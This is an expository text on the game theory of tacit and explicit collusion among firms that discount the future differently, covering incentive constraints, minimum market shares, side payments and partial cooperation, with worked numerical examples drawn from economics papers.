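# Collusion among members who discount the future differently

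## Collusion as a repeated game and the meaning of a discount factor

Collusion is an arrangement among competing sellers to keep prices above the competitive level and share the extra profit. In explicit collusion, or a cartel, the members meet and agree on prices. In tacit collusion, the sellers don't communicate, and each keeps its price high on the understanding that the others will too. Antitrust law usually bans explicit collusion, so a member can't go to court when another member cheats. Collusion lasts only while each member expects to earn more by complying than by cheating, whether the members are firms, the managers who run them, or software agents that set prices for a principal (the person or firm they act for).

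Economists model collusion as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same situation each round and can react to what the others did earlier. Andersson (2006), in *Bargaining in Collusive Markets*, traces the approach to a 1971 paper by James Friedman, who showed that firms that care enough about the future can sustain better outcomes than they would get under competition. Friedman let firms differ in how much they value the future, but most later theorists did not. Obara and Zincenko (2017), in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, complain that almost every model in the field assumes all firms are equally patient. Harrington (1989), in *Collusion among asymmetric firms*, was an early exception.

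### The benchmark market

A market has n sellers of one identical good, all with the same constant cost per unit, and buyers go to whoever is cheapest. The unit of money is chosen so that the sellers' combined profit at the agreed price is 1 per round. A seller that slightly undercuts this price wins every customer and earns the whole 1 for that round, ignoring the small loss from the lower price. The others see it, and from the next round on everyone sells at cost and earns 0 forever. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, uses this market as its base case, as do many textbooks.

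If the sellers met only once, they would make no profit. If they all charged a price above cost, any of them could cut its price slightly and take the whole market. Another could then undercut that price, and undercutting would stop being profitable only when price equaled cost. At that point, a seller that raised its price would lose its buyers and one that lowered it would make a loss, so no seller would have a reason to change its price. This competitive outcome is the one-shot equilibrium.

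Defection means breaking the collusive agreement for an immediate gain, here by undercutting. Members punish it by returning permanently to the one-shot equilibrium, a price war that never ends. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

Ivaldi and colleagues stress that retaliation must be in the punishers' own interest when the time comes. The permanent price war meets this condition because, if everyone else sells at cost, no seller can do better than to sell at cost as well. It is also the harshest punishment this market allows, because it leaves a defector with zero future profit, and a seller can always secure that much by pricing at cost, as Dal Bó (2007) points out in *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations*. So if the threat of a permanent price war can't sustain a division of profits, no milder threat can.

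Real price wars end, but the model assumes a permanent one, which makes collusion look easier to sustain. In the lecture notes *Game Theory*, Slantchev (2004) analyses shorter punishments in a two-player game whose payoffs, after a change of units, give the same incentives as the benchmark with two sellers. One round of punishment never deters anyone, however patient. Two rounds are enough for players who value next round's profit at 0.62 or more of this round's. As the punishment lengthens, this requirement falls towards 0.5, the figure for a permanent war.

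### The incentive constraint

The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of profit received one round later. A patient member has a high δ and an impatient member has a low one. A myopic member has a δ of zero and cares only about the current round.

A unit of profit two rounds away is worth δ² today, three rounds away δ³, and so on. A steady income of 1 per round, starting now, is therefore worth

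S = 1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + …

Multiplying S by δ gives the same series without its first term, so S − δS = 1 and S = 1/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9 the endless stream is worth 10 rounds' profit, and with δ = 0.5 it is worth only 2.

Now give a member the share s of the joint profit in every round. Complying is worth s/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth 1, all of it now, followed by zeros. The member complies if

s/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.

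A member's incentive constraint is that its discounted profit from complying must be at least its discounted profit from defecting and being punished. This comparison is the same in every round, so a member with no reason to defect today won't have one later.

If the n sellers split the profit equally, then s = 1/n and the constraint becomes (1/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (n − 1)/n.

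Ivaldi and colleagues also express the threshold as an interest rate. If a firm's discount factor reflects only an interest rate R per round, then δ = 1/(1 + R), and an equal split holds as long as R is at most 1/(n − 1).

| Sellers | Each one's share | Lowest δ that sustains an equal split | Highest interest rate per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 5 | 1/5 | 0.80 | 25% |

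Collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers, because each member has less income to lose in a price war and a defector gains more by taking customers from more rivals. Two sellers with a δ of 0.6 could hold the monopoly price, but three would have to sell at cost. The size of the market doesn't affect the condition, since a bigger market raises the gain from defecting and the future income in the same proportion.

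The all-or-nothing result (the full monopoly price above the threshold, no collusion below it) is specific to this simple market, and Ivaldi and colleagues warn against reading too much into it. In richer models, firms can sustain some of the price increase, but not all of it, over a middle range of δ.

The agreement also depends on two other assumptions. The sellers don't know of any last round; if they did, they would defect in that round, and therefore in every round before it. They also see every defection. In a variant that Ivaldi and colleagues describe, each of two firms observes only its own sales, and demand vanishes for a round with probability μ, so a firm without customers can't tell whether demand vanished or its rival cheated. Collusion then requires a δ of at least 1/(2(1 − μ)), which is 0.625 when μ is one in five, and it is impossible once μ passes one half.

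### What a discount factor combines

A single number δ hides several different facts about a member. It helps to separate them, because they respond to different things.

The most familiar reason for discounting is a pure preference for money now over money later. A firm has this preference mostly because of interest, since a euro today can earn a return or pay off a loan. Let r be the yearly discount rate with continuous compounding, so that an ordinary yearly interest rate R corresponds to r = ln(1 + R).

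The discount factor can also reflect the chance that the relationship ends. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Infinitely Repeated Games*, give two equivalent readings of it. Either the player cares less about later rounds, or it cares about them just as much but the game stops after each round with probability 1 − δ. Dal Bó gives the example of a product that may become obsolete. In this model, a perfectly patient seller with a 60% chance of still being in the market next round behaves exactly like a seller that is certain to survive but discounts next round's profit by a factor of 0.6.

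The remaining component is the length of a round, Δ, which is the time that passes before the others punish a defection. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two firms that fix their prices for T periods. A defector then takes the whole market for T periods before anyone can respond, so the condition δ ≥ 1/2 becomes δ^T ≥ 1/2. With T = 12, the discount factor per period must be at least about 0.94. They get the same threshold when the firms sell only once every T periods. They cite the US government, which bought vaccines in bulk to make each auction larger and the next one more distant, and so undo collusion among the suppliers.

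Putting the pieces together, with q for the chance that the relationship survives to the next round:

δ = q × exp(−rΔ).

For a seller with r = 0.10 and a three-month lag before punishment, the interest part of δ is exp(−0.025), or about 0.975. If the relationship is certain to continue, δ is well above the level needed to collude in a group of five. If the relationship has an even chance of ending each quarter, δ falls to 0.49 with r unchanged, and the seller won't keep to an equal split even with a single partner.

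Growing demand has the opposite effect. Ivaldi and colleagues find that firms act as if their discount factor were (1 + g)δ when the market grows at a rate g per round, with g negative in a shrinking market. They add that growth may also attract entrants, which makes collusion harder, so the net effect depends on how easily firms can enter.

The separation matters when members differ. The lag Δ is often the same for all of them, since it depends on how fast prices become visible and how fast anyone can change them. The risk that the market disappears is also shared. The discount rate r and the risk that a member leaves are specific to each member. Shorter lags shrink the differences in discount factors that come from r. Suppose one firm discounts at 8% a year and another at 27.5%. If punishment takes a year, their discount factors are 0.93 and 0.78, and the second firm falls just short of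 the 0.80 it would need in a group of five. If punishment takes a month, the discount factors are 0.994 and 0.980, both well above 0.80.

### Why members differ

Obara and Zincenko give two broad reasons why firms discount future profit at different rates. One is the cost of capital. A firm that pays more to borrow, for example because lenders can't judge how sound it is, values immediate cash more. Parilina and Tampieri (2022), in *Faking Patience with Tacit Collusion*, expect this of small firms in particular.

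The other reason is that managers make the decisions, and a manager's horizon needn't match the firm's. Obara and Zincenko draw on older work in corporate finance for this point. M. P. Narayanan argued in 1985 that a manager whose ability is still unknown may prefer projects with quick returns, in order to raise his wage. Jeremy Stein argued in 1989 that managers focus on the short term when their pay depends heavily on the current share price. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1990 that investors with short horizons produce managers with short horizons, because a low share price can lead to a manager losing his job. Parilina and Tampieri add the case of a manager who is close to retirement or about to change company. Such a manager may be patient in private life but still give next year's cartel profits little weight, because someone else will get the credit for them. In the formula,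 an expected departure lowers q rather than raising r.

Firms' discount rates differ widely in practice. For *Corporate Discount Rates*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) had a team read some 74,000 paragraphs from listed companies' calls with analysts and investors from 2002 to 2021 and record the minimum return that each firm said it required on new investments. Across 1,284 firms, the average was 15.7% a year, with a range from 8% at the 5th percentile to 27.5% at the 95th. The firms' own estimates of their cost of capital were lower and varied less, averaging 8.4% with a range from 4% to 12.8%.

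Some of that spread arises because many firms set a high required return to cover head-office costs that they leave out of their project calculations. Among the firms that clearly counted all such costs, the average was 11.5%. It is also unclear which rate applies to a pricing decision. The software company Intuit told analysts in early 2014 that its cost of capital was about 9 to 9.5% and its required return 15%. With yearly rounds, its δ is 0.92 using the cost of capital or 0.87 using the required return.

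The differences seem to last. In *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, a later summary of their research, Gormsen and Huber (2025) report that most firms change their discount rate less than once in five years. They also find that the gap between discount rate and cost of capital is wider at firms that face little competition or tight financial constraints. So it is reasonable, as a first approximation, to treat a firm's r as stable.

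But differences in r alone rarely decide whether a small group can collude. At the average rate of 15.7%, two equal sellers could sustain the benchmark agreement even if it took more than four and a half years to punish a defection, and five sellers could do so with a lag of about a year and a half. At 27.5%, the limits are still almost three years for two sellers and eleven months for five. A discount factor of 0.4, which is common in theoretical examples, would mean an interest rate of 150% per round. When a member of a real cartel is that impatient, the more likely causes are a manager who is about to leave, a firm close to failure, or a market where cheating stays hidden for years.

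### Two expectations about mixed groups

Suppose two sellers split the profit equally, one with a δ of 0.8 and the other with a δ of 0.4. Defecting is worth 1 to either seller. Complying is worth 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 to the patient seller and 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 to the impatient one.

In the example, the impatient seller's constraint fails, which fits the natural expectation that impatient members defect first. But if both sellers know these numbers, the patient one expects to be undercut and has no reason to charge the high price even once, so the agreement never starts. An actual defection has to surprise the other members, either because the defector's patience has dropped or because they didn't know it was impatient.

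The other expectation is that patient sellers must concede larger shares to impatient ones. The patient seller has a lot of slack, since 2.5 is far above 1, so it can give up some of its share until the impatient seller also prefers to comply. Obara and Zincenko describe collusion among unequal firms in these terms. Andersson gives a reason to doubt that this always holds. When the two sellers have to bargain over the split, the patient one is less eager to settle and can use that to push for a larger share.

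## The smallest share that keeps an impatient member from defecting

The partner's incentive constraint determines how much of its half the patient seller in the last example must give up. Multiplying both sides of s/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 by 1 − δ gives

s ≥ 1 − δ.

A member's minimum share is therefore 1 − δ. The seller with a δ of 0.4 needs at least 0.6 of the joint profit, and the seller with a δ of 0.8 needs at least 0.2. These add up to only 0.8, so the two can collude if the patient seller accepts a share between 0.2 and 0.4.

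The smallest share that keeps a member from defecting is 1 − δ. The member can take 1 by defecting today, or it can comply and take 1 next round, which is worth δ today. Its profit this round has to make up the difference. If the member discounts only because of an interest rate R per round, the minimum share is R/(1 + R), so at a rate of 10% it needs about 9% of the profits.

At its minimum share, every member values the agreement at exactly 1, however patient it is. An impatient member needs more profit per round to reach that value, so its larger minimum share doesn't make the agreement worth more to it than to a patient member.

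The price cancels out of the constraint, as the size of the market does, and Andersson derives the same minimum share for any collusive price and any demand curve. So a group can't keep an impatient member from defecting by setting a lower price.

### Adding up the minimum shares

The members' shares can't add up to more than 1, so collusion with constant shares requires the minimum shares to add up to 1 or less. With n members, the sum of the minimum shares is n minus the sum of the discount factors. The requirement becomes

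δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ ≥ n − 1,

and dividing by n gives the average-patience condition: the average δ must be at least (n − 1)/n. The condition is also sufficient. If it holds, the group can give every member its minimum share and divide the remainder however it likes.

Ortner (2026) notes in *Leader-Driven Collusion* that Harrington established this result in 1989 for agreements that stay the same from round to round. Obara and Zincenko proved it for all equilibria, including those in which prices and shares change over time. Above the threshold, the members can sustain any price between cost and the monopoly price, but below it they compete in every round of every equilibrium.

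The threshold is the same as for equally patient sellers, but it applies to the average discount factor instead of a common δ. Obara and Zincenko conclude that differences in patience don't in themselves discourage collusion. Like two sellers with discount factors of 0.5, sellers with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.1 can just barely collude, but only if the patient one accepts a tenth of the market.

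The table applies the condition to two groups of three, for which the required average is 0.67.

| Group | δ | Value of complying with an equal split | Minimum share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average δ 0.73 | 0.9 | 3.33 | 0.1 |
| | 0.8 | 1.67 | 0.2 |
| | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Average δ 0.63 | 0.9 | 3.33 | 0.1 |
| | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.4 |
| | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.6 |

In the group that averages 0.73, an equal split fails because the seller with a δ of 0.5 would defect. Complying is worth only 0.67 to it, while defecting is worth 1. To stay, it needs 0.17 of the market on top of its third. The other two can give up as much as 0.37 between them before either would defect, so the split would work if they took 0.25 each and the impatient seller took 0.5.

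The minimum shares here add up to 0.8, which leaves 0.2 to bargain over. Even if the most patient seller wins the whole 0.2, its total is 0.3, which is less than an equal share. The least patient seller gets at least 0.5 under any constant division that prevents defection.

A member will keep to the agreement if its share and its δ add up to at least 1, and will defect otherwise. In the group that averages 0.63, the two impatient members would defect from an equal split, and together they need another 0.33 of the market to stay. The patient member can give up only 0.23 before it would defect too. Giving the others the full 0.33 would leave it with nothing, and it would undercut them.

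A seller with a δ of 0.1 can still belong to a colluding group if its two partners each have a δ of 0.95. It takes 90% of the profit and they take 5% each. In the benchmark market, no group with a myopic member can collude, however patient the others are, because the myopic member's minimum share is the whole market and the others need a share too.

The same arithmetic limits how far a group can grow. A new member with discount factor δ needs a share of at least 1 − δ, which must come from what the existing members' minimum shares leave over. The group with 0.2 to spare can admit a fourth seller only if that seller's δ is at least 0.8.

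*Profit-Sharing vs Price-Fixing Collusion with Heterogeneous Firms* (Hattori, 2021) summarises Harrington's paper as finding that more myopic firms receive larger quotas. The incentive constraints alone impose that order only on the minimum shares. In the group whose discount factors average 0.73, shares of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 meet every member's constraint, although the most patient seller gets more than the next most patient one. The gap is much wider in Ortner's seven-firm example, where the leader has a δ of 0.92 and the other six have a δ of 0.9. If the leader picks the constant arrangement that suits it best, each of the others gets its minimum of 0.1 and the leader keeps 0.4, five times its own minimum. Almost all of that comes from its right to pick the arrangement rather than its extra patience.

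How the members divide the remainder also affects who defects first if conditions get worse. With shares of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the least patient seller's 0.5 is already its minimum, so any new risk to the market would make it defect while the others still preferred to comply. With shares of about 0.18, 0.27 and 0.55, all three sellers comply until the chance that the market survives to the next round falls below 91%, when they all defect. Under any other constant division, at least one seller defects at a higher chance of survival. Andersson reports that Friedman's 1971 paper made a similar choice among possible agreements, assuming that firms pick the one that leaves them equally tempted to deviate. Andersson calls that assumption ad hoc, since firms that bargain have no obvious reason to follow it.

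### Why changing the shares over time can't rescue a group

Members who differ in patience can both gain by trading profit over time, with the impatient member earning more early and the patient member earning more later. One might expect such a trade to sustain collusion in a group that narrowly fails the average-patience condition.

The impatient member can still defect after taking its early profits. Let V be the value to a member, in a given round, of everything it will earn under the agreement from that round on. Ortner shows that a group can sustain a path of prices and shares if and only if, in every round, each member's V is at least as large as the joint profit, which a member could take by undercutting. A member may get less than its minimum share in one round, but the group then owes it more later. A seller that gets nothing this round needs about 11% of the market from the next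 round on if its δ is 0.9, and the entire market if its δ is 0.5.

The average-patience condition follows from adding up these debts. Suppose the price stays at the monopoly level, so that the joint profit is always 1. Write each member's V as 1 + e, where e is its slack and can't be negative. A member's V today equals its share today plus δ times its V tomorrow:

1 + e(today) = share + δ × (1 + e(tomorrow)).

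Now add this up over all n members. Their shares sum to 1, so

sum of δ × e(tomorrow) = sum of e(today) + (n − 1 − sum of δ).

If the average δ is below (n − 1)/n, the term in brackets is positive. Since every δ is below 1, the total slack must then grow by more than that term in every round. For the group with discount factors of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the term is 0.1. But a market that earns 1 per round can't be worth more than 10 to these sellers in total, even if the most patient one gets all of it, so their total slack can't exceed 7. The slack would have to pass that limit within 70 rounds, so no such plan exists, whatever order it pays the members in.

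A group might also try a low price at first and a higher one later, so that there is less to steal while the members wait for larger profits. This fails for a similar reason. Let p be the joint profit in the current round, and let g be the smaller of (n − 1)/(sum of δ) and 1/(largest δ). If the average δ is too low, g is greater than 1. No member's V is below p, and no member's gδ is above 1, so

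sum of (1 − gδ) × V(today) ≥ (n − g × sum of δ) × p ≥ p.

The sum of the members' δ × V tomorrow must equal the sum of V today minus p. By the inequality above, that is at least g times the sum of δ × V today. So the weighted total of what the group owes grows by a factor of at least g each round, which means at least 5% for the group with δ of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Profits have an upper limit, so the promises eventually exceed what profits can cover again.

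Trade over time can raise what members earn in groups that meet the condition, but it doesn't let more groups collude.

### The length of a round

The minimum share rises with the length of a round, Δ. For a member that is certain to stay in the market and has a yearly discount rate r, the minimum share is 1 − exp(−rΔ), with Δ in years. The table compares sellers that discount at 10% and 50% a year.

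| Time before punishment | Minimum share at 10% a year | Minimum share at 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Three months | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| One month | 0.01 | 0.04 |

If punishing a defection takes a year, the impatient seller in a group of four would need well over an equal share of the profit. If punishment takes a month, 4% is enough, and almost any division the group might agree on would give the seller that much.

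For short delays, the minimum share is approximately rΔ. The impatient seller still needs about five times the patient seller's share, but both shares are small.

Adjustable shares matter more when punishment is slow. If the two sellers in the table split the cartel's profit equally, the impatient one defects once the delay before punishment exceeds about 1.4 years. If the patient one can give up some of its share, the cartel can survive a delay of up to about 2.8 years.

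Whether faster punishment lowers a member's minimum share depends on why the member is impatient. If a member might go bankrupt at any time during the year, a shorter round leaves less time for that to happen, so the member's minimum share falls. But if the relationship has a 40% chance of ending after each round, regardless of the round's length, every member needs at least 0.4 of the market. Three members then can't collude, because their minimum shares add up to more than the whole market. A myopic member needs the whole market however short the round is.

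### Changing what a defector can gain or lose

The figure 1 − δ relies on a defector taking the entire market for one round and earning nothing afterwards. Suppose instead that defecting brings a member d in the first round and w in each round of the price war, both measured as fractions of the joint profit under collusion. The member complies if s/(1 − δ) ≥ d + δw/(1 − δ), which rearranges to

s ≥ (1 − δ)d + δw.

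The minimum share is a weighted average of what a defector gains, d, and what it still earns under punishment, w. The more impatient the member is, the greater the weight on d. In the benchmark market, d = 1 and w = 0.

If a firm lacks the capacity to serve the whole market, d is smaller. In an extension with equally patient firms, Ortner finds that a firm able to supply only a fraction K of the market needs a share of (1 − δ)K, provided that its rivals can serve the whole market without it. Under that condition, profits in the price war are zero. If the rivals had less capacity, a defector could keep selling above cost during the war, and w would be positive.

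Obara and Zincenko find that when all firms have the same capacity limit, they need a higher average δ to sustain a price closer to the monopoly price, so some groups that can't sustain the monopoly price can sustain a lower one. This is probably because buyers purchase less at a higher price, so a defector with a given capacity can take a larger fraction of the market.

In a market where three sellers have no production costs and buyers purchase 1 − p units at price p, the monopoly price is 0.5. If each seller can produce at most 0.5 units, an undercutter at the monopoly price can serve every buyer, and the average discount factor required for collusion is still 0.67. At a price of 0.2, buyers want 0.8 units, so an undercutter can serve only five eighths of that demand and the required average drops to 0.47. The group with discount factors of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, which couldn't collude at all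 in the benchmark market, can sustain any price up to 0.45. At 0.45, it earns 99% of the monopoly profit.

Unequal capacities can help further, as Obara and Zincenko also illustrate. If the impatient members have little capacity, they have less to gain from defecting, so the group can retain them with smaller shares.

The timing of price announcements can also reduce d. In *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors* (Liu, 2024), some firms publish their prices before others in the same round. A firm that goes first gains nothing by cutting its price, because the firms that follow can undercut it before the round is over. Liu finds that this relaxes the incentive constraints. In the agreement Liu derives, every firm except the most patient one eventually earns nothing, but none of them defects, whereas such firms would undercut immediately in the benchmark market.

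Changes in demand make the minimum share vary from round to round. Ortner models a market where the price buyers will pay varies randomly around an average. A defector gains more in a boom, while its future losses stay the same. If this round's joint profit is x times the average, a member whose constraint just holds in every round needs a share of 1 − δ/x. For a seller with a δ of 0.9, profits 5% above average raise the required share from 10% to 14%, and profits 5% below average lower it to 5%. The leader gives up market share in booms and takes it back in slumps. Ortner points out that US Steel's market share moved this way in the early 1900s. This pattern fits the model but is weak evidence of collusion, since a dominant firm might lose share in booms for other reasons, and the US Supreme Court cleared the company of monopolization in 1920.

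Unequal costs make w positive for the cheaper producer. In Hattori's two-firm model, a price war lowers the price only to the higher of the two firms' costs, so the low-cost firm still makes a profit. If unit costs are 9 and 11 and buyers purchase 30 − p units at price p, the low-cost firm earns about 110 as a monopolist and 38 in a price war. If it makes all the sales and pays its rival to stay out, it needs 41% of the joint profit when its δ is 0.9, compared with 10% if costs were equal. Its minimum share never falls below 34%, however patient it is, because it can earn that much in a price war. If both firms are equally patient, they need a δ of at least 0.55, compared with 0.50 under equal costs. Hattori concludes that, in general, a cost gap raises the average δ the firms need.

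Ortner assumes a harsher price war than Hattori does, in which the high-cost firms also charge the low-cost firm's cost. The low-cost firm then serves all the buyers but earns nothing, so its minimum share goes back to 1 − δ. This is an equilibrium because the high-cost firms sell nothing and so lose nothing, but they would lose money on any unit they did sell, which makes Hattori's assumption safer.

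In all of these calculations, the members can choose their market shares. Many cartels seem able to do this. Andersson cites a review by Harrington of about twenty European Commission cartel decisions, in which almost every cartel had coordinated both prices and market shares. But Hattori notes that cartels in shops and online retail can't directly control where customers buy. If customers divide themselves equally among sellers charging the same price, a patient member can't pass some of its share to an impatient one, and the average-patience condition no longer determines whether the group can collude.

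## Groups that cannot adjust shares, and payments between members

When members can't adjust their market shares, collusion lasts only if each member finds it worthwhile to comply at whatever profit the arrangement happens to give it. AI agents are in the same position in pricing tests where a fixed demand formula divides the customers among them.

### The least patient member sets the limit

Let C be a member's profit per round when everyone complies, D its profit in the round when it defects, and P its profit per round in the price war that follows. Solved for δ, the member's incentive constraint is

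δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

The numerator is the one-time gain from defecting, and the denominator is that gain plus the profit lost in each later round. If all members have the same profits, they face the same threshold, and the group can collude only if its least patient member meets it. Five sellers who split the benchmark market equally each need a δ of at least 0.80. If four of them have a δ of 0.99 and the fifth has 0.75, the agreement fails even though the average δ is 0.94.

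Suppose two firms each choose a high or a low price. If both choose high, each earns 3. If one undercuts, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. If both choose low, each earns 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. The threshold discount factor is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Suppose one firm has a δ of 0.9 and the other 0.4. The patient firm values complying at 30 and defecting at 14. The impatient firm values complying at 5 and defecting at 5.67, so it defects. The average δ is 0.65, well above the threshold, but the patient firm's large surplus doesn't prevent the defection unless the firm can pass some of it to its partner.

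### Paying the impatient member to comply

The patient firm could offer a side payment of t at the end of every round in which its partner kept the price high. The partner then complies if (3 + t)/0.6 ≥ 5.67, so 0.4 per round is enough.

The payer must also prefer colluding to defecting. After paying 0.4 it keeps 2.6 per round, which is worth 26 to it, compared with 14 from defecting. It would pay up to 1.6 per round rather than undercut. It also has to be willing to pay once its partner has complied. It will pay because refusing would save 0.4 but start a price war that costs it 1.6 in every later round.

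If the patient firm pays at the start of each round instead, the payment needed to keep the impatient firm from undercutting rises from 0.4 to 1.0. The impatient firm can now keep the money and undercut anyway, so only later payments deter it. Without payments, defecting is worth 0.67 more to it than complying. A payment of t every round is worth 1.67t to the impatient firm if this round's payment is included, but the later payments alone are worth only 0.67t. Payments that arrive a full round late are also worth only 0.67t, so they too have to be 1.0. The patient firm still does best by paying 1.0 each round and complying. It keeps 2 per round, worth 20, while paying once and then undercutting is worth 13 and refusing to pay is worth 10.

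With payment at the end of the round, the receiver needs at least 2 − 4δ and the payer will pay at most 4δ − 2, where δ is each firm's own discount factor. A suitable payment exists whenever the two discount factors average at least 0.5, so the average matters again. The condition is stricter for payment in advance, because the receiver needs at least 2/δ − 4 and the payer will pay at most 4 − 2/δ. For example, firms with discount factors of 0.8 and 0.3 can collude with payment afterwards but not with payment in advance.

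These payments run from the patient firm to the impatient one. *The optimal degree of cooperation in the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Fong and Surti, 2009) finds that when both players are patient enough, the impatient one instead repeatedly pays the patient one in the best equilibria, and both cooperate fully. This is probably because neither needs to be paid to cooperate, so the payments let the impatient player take more profit early and pay it back later. The paper also finds that when the discount factors are far apart, full cooperation need not give the best result, even if it maximizes joint profit in each round.

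Cash payments would leave a trail for the authorities, but members can compensate each other in other ways. One firm can make concessions to another in a different market where both compete. Hattori cites work by Clark and Houde on gasoline cartels in Canada, which let the retailers with the lowest costs raise their prices last, so those retailers had extra customers during the delay.

### Sharing profits or only fixing a price

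Hattori compares two agreements that a low-cost and a high-cost firm could make. Under profit-sharing, the low-cost firm serves the whole market at its own monopoly price and pays its rival to stay out. Under price-fixing, both firms charge the same price, each serves half the customers, and neither pays the other. In each case the firms settle the terms by Nash bargaining, which maximizes the product of their gains over competition.

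Suppose the unit costs are 1 and 3 and buyers purchase 20 − p units at price p. Profit-sharing gives the low-cost firm 62 per round and its rival a payment of 28. Price-fixing gives the low-cost firm about 45 and its rival about 36, so the low-cost firm prefers to share profits and its rival prefers to fix the price.

The table shows how patient each firm has to be.

| Agreement | Lowest δ for the low-cost firm | Lowest δ for the high-cost firm |
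|---|---|---|
| Price-fixing | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Profit-sharing, payment after prices are set | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Profit-sharing, payment before prices are set | 0 | 0.72 |

Under price-fixing, the low-cost firm is harder to keep in the agreement, because it could earn 90 by undercutting and would still earn 34 in a price war. Under profit-sharing, the high-cost firm is harder to keep, because it receives 28 but could earn 71 in one round by entering the market at a slightly lower price.

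If the two firms are equally patient, profit-sharing is easier to sustain than price-fixing. If the low-cost firm has a δ of 0.85 and the high-cost firm 0.55, only price-fixing can be sustained. Hattori considers it natural for the low-cost firm to be more patient, since efficient firms borrow more cheaply, managers who perform badly lose their jobs sooner, and far-sighted managers invest more in cutting costs. This difference in patience would help explain why some cartels only fix a price, in addition to the usual reason that side payments are easier to detect.

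But the explanation works only if the payment stays at the level the firms first negotiated. In the example, raising it from 28 to just over 32 makes both firms comply. Hattori proves that whenever price-fixing is sustainable, some larger payment makes profit-sharing sustainable too. So impatience forces firms into the less profitable agreement only if something also stops them from raising the payment, such as the low-cost firm not knowing how impatient its rival is.

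Paying in advance changes which firm has to be patient. If the low-cost firm doesn't pay, its rival competes in that same round. Once the low-cost firm has paid, it serves every buyer at its best price and has nothing to gain by changing that price. Even a myopic low-cost firm will therefore keep to the agreement. The high-cost firm needs more patience than if it were paid afterwards, because it can take the payment of 28 and then undercut. A cartel between a myopic low-cost firm and a rival with a δ of 0.75 therefore works only with payment in advance.

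### Partial cooperation in mixed groups

A group that can't pay its impatient members may still let them cooperate less. Haag and Lagunoff (2002), in *On the Size and Structure of Group Cooperation*, analyse a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each member chooses a level of cooperation between 0 and 1. The level can represent effort, or the probability of cooperating if the others can observe that probability. A member's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from playing against each of the others. Haag and Lagunoff look for the highest average level of cooperation that the group can sustain when each member keeps its own level the same in every round.

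With the profits of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used above, their condition gives a simple formula. If the others cooperate at an average level r, a member with discount factor δ will cooperate up to the level

4δr/(1 + r),

or fully if this exceeds 1. Against a partner that cooperates fully, the firm with a δ of 0.4 cooperates at 0.8. Its partner with a δ of 0.9 still finds full cooperation worthwhile, so the pair averages 0.9.

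The permitted cheating works as a side payment. The impatient firm earns 3.4 per round, the same as with a payment of 0.4. But the patient firm earns 2.4 instead of 2.6, because joint profit falls from 6 to 5 each time its partner undercuts. If the firms can transfer money safely, a payment is the cheaper way to keep the impatient firm in the cartel.

Two firms, each with a δ of 0.65, would cooperate fully, so unequal discount factors with the same average lower cooperation from 1 to 0.9. *On the size and structure of group cooperation* (Pardo, 2011), a set of lecture slides, gives a more extreme example with equivalent payoffs. Two players with a δ of 0.5 cooperate fully. With discount factors of 0.75 and 0.25, the impatient player's level drops to 0.5, and the patient player can't make up for the drop because it was already cooperating fully.

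Patient members also hold back when their partners cooperate little, because they then have little future cooperation to lose. A firm with a δ of 0.9 that faces one with 0.1 cooperates at only 0.31, since its partner's level is 0.10. Haag and Lagunoff prove that a wider spread around the same average never raises their measure, and lowers it whenever the group started with some but not full cooperation. If every member is above the full-cooperation threshold both before and after the change, the spread does not lower it. In the journal version, Haag and Lagunoff (2007) extend the result on spreads to a wider class of games with free riding.

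They also find, more surprisingly, that a larger group can cooperate more. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson had argued that larger groups are worse at overcoming free riding. Suppose the pair with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.1 doubles to two members of each kind. Each patient member now has another patient member to cooperate with. Each impatient member now faces another impatient one, which gives it some reason to cooperate less, but the patient members' response is stronger. They move to full cooperation, and the group's average cooperation rises from about 0.2 to 0.58.

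Doubling the pair with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4 has the opposite effect. The patient members were already cooperating fully, while the impatient members cooperate less, so average cooperation falls from 0.90 to 0.88. Haag and Lagunoff show that enlarging a group raises average cooperation if the group is not too small to begin with, the loss from being exploited is smaller than the gain from exploiting others, and the members who cooperate only partly are patient enough on average. If everyone has the same δ, group size does not affect average cooperation.

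This is poor evidence that large cartels are stable. Haag and Lagunoff choose payoffs that keep the temptation to defect the same as the group grows, and they admit that it is harder to observe everyone's behaviour in a large group. In the benchmark market, the temptation grows with the number of sellers. Two sellers with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4 can collude there if they adjust their shares, but two such pairs in one market can't, because four sellers need an average discount factor of at least 0.75.

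The average-patience condition, under which only the average counts, assumes that patient sellers can give up market share to impatient ones. Haag and Lagunoff allow no such transfer, so their finding that uneven patience reduces cooperation does not contradict the condition. If the players in their two-player game can make side payments at the end of each round, full cooperation again depends only on average patience, as calculated above. If the payments are made in advance, the spread in patience still matters, because an impatient receiver gives little weight to the payments it would lose by defecting.

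### A lower price or a smaller group

A group without side payments can also aim for a lower price. This doesn't help in the benchmark market, but it does where a lower price reduces the gain from defecting faster than it reduces the profit from colluding.

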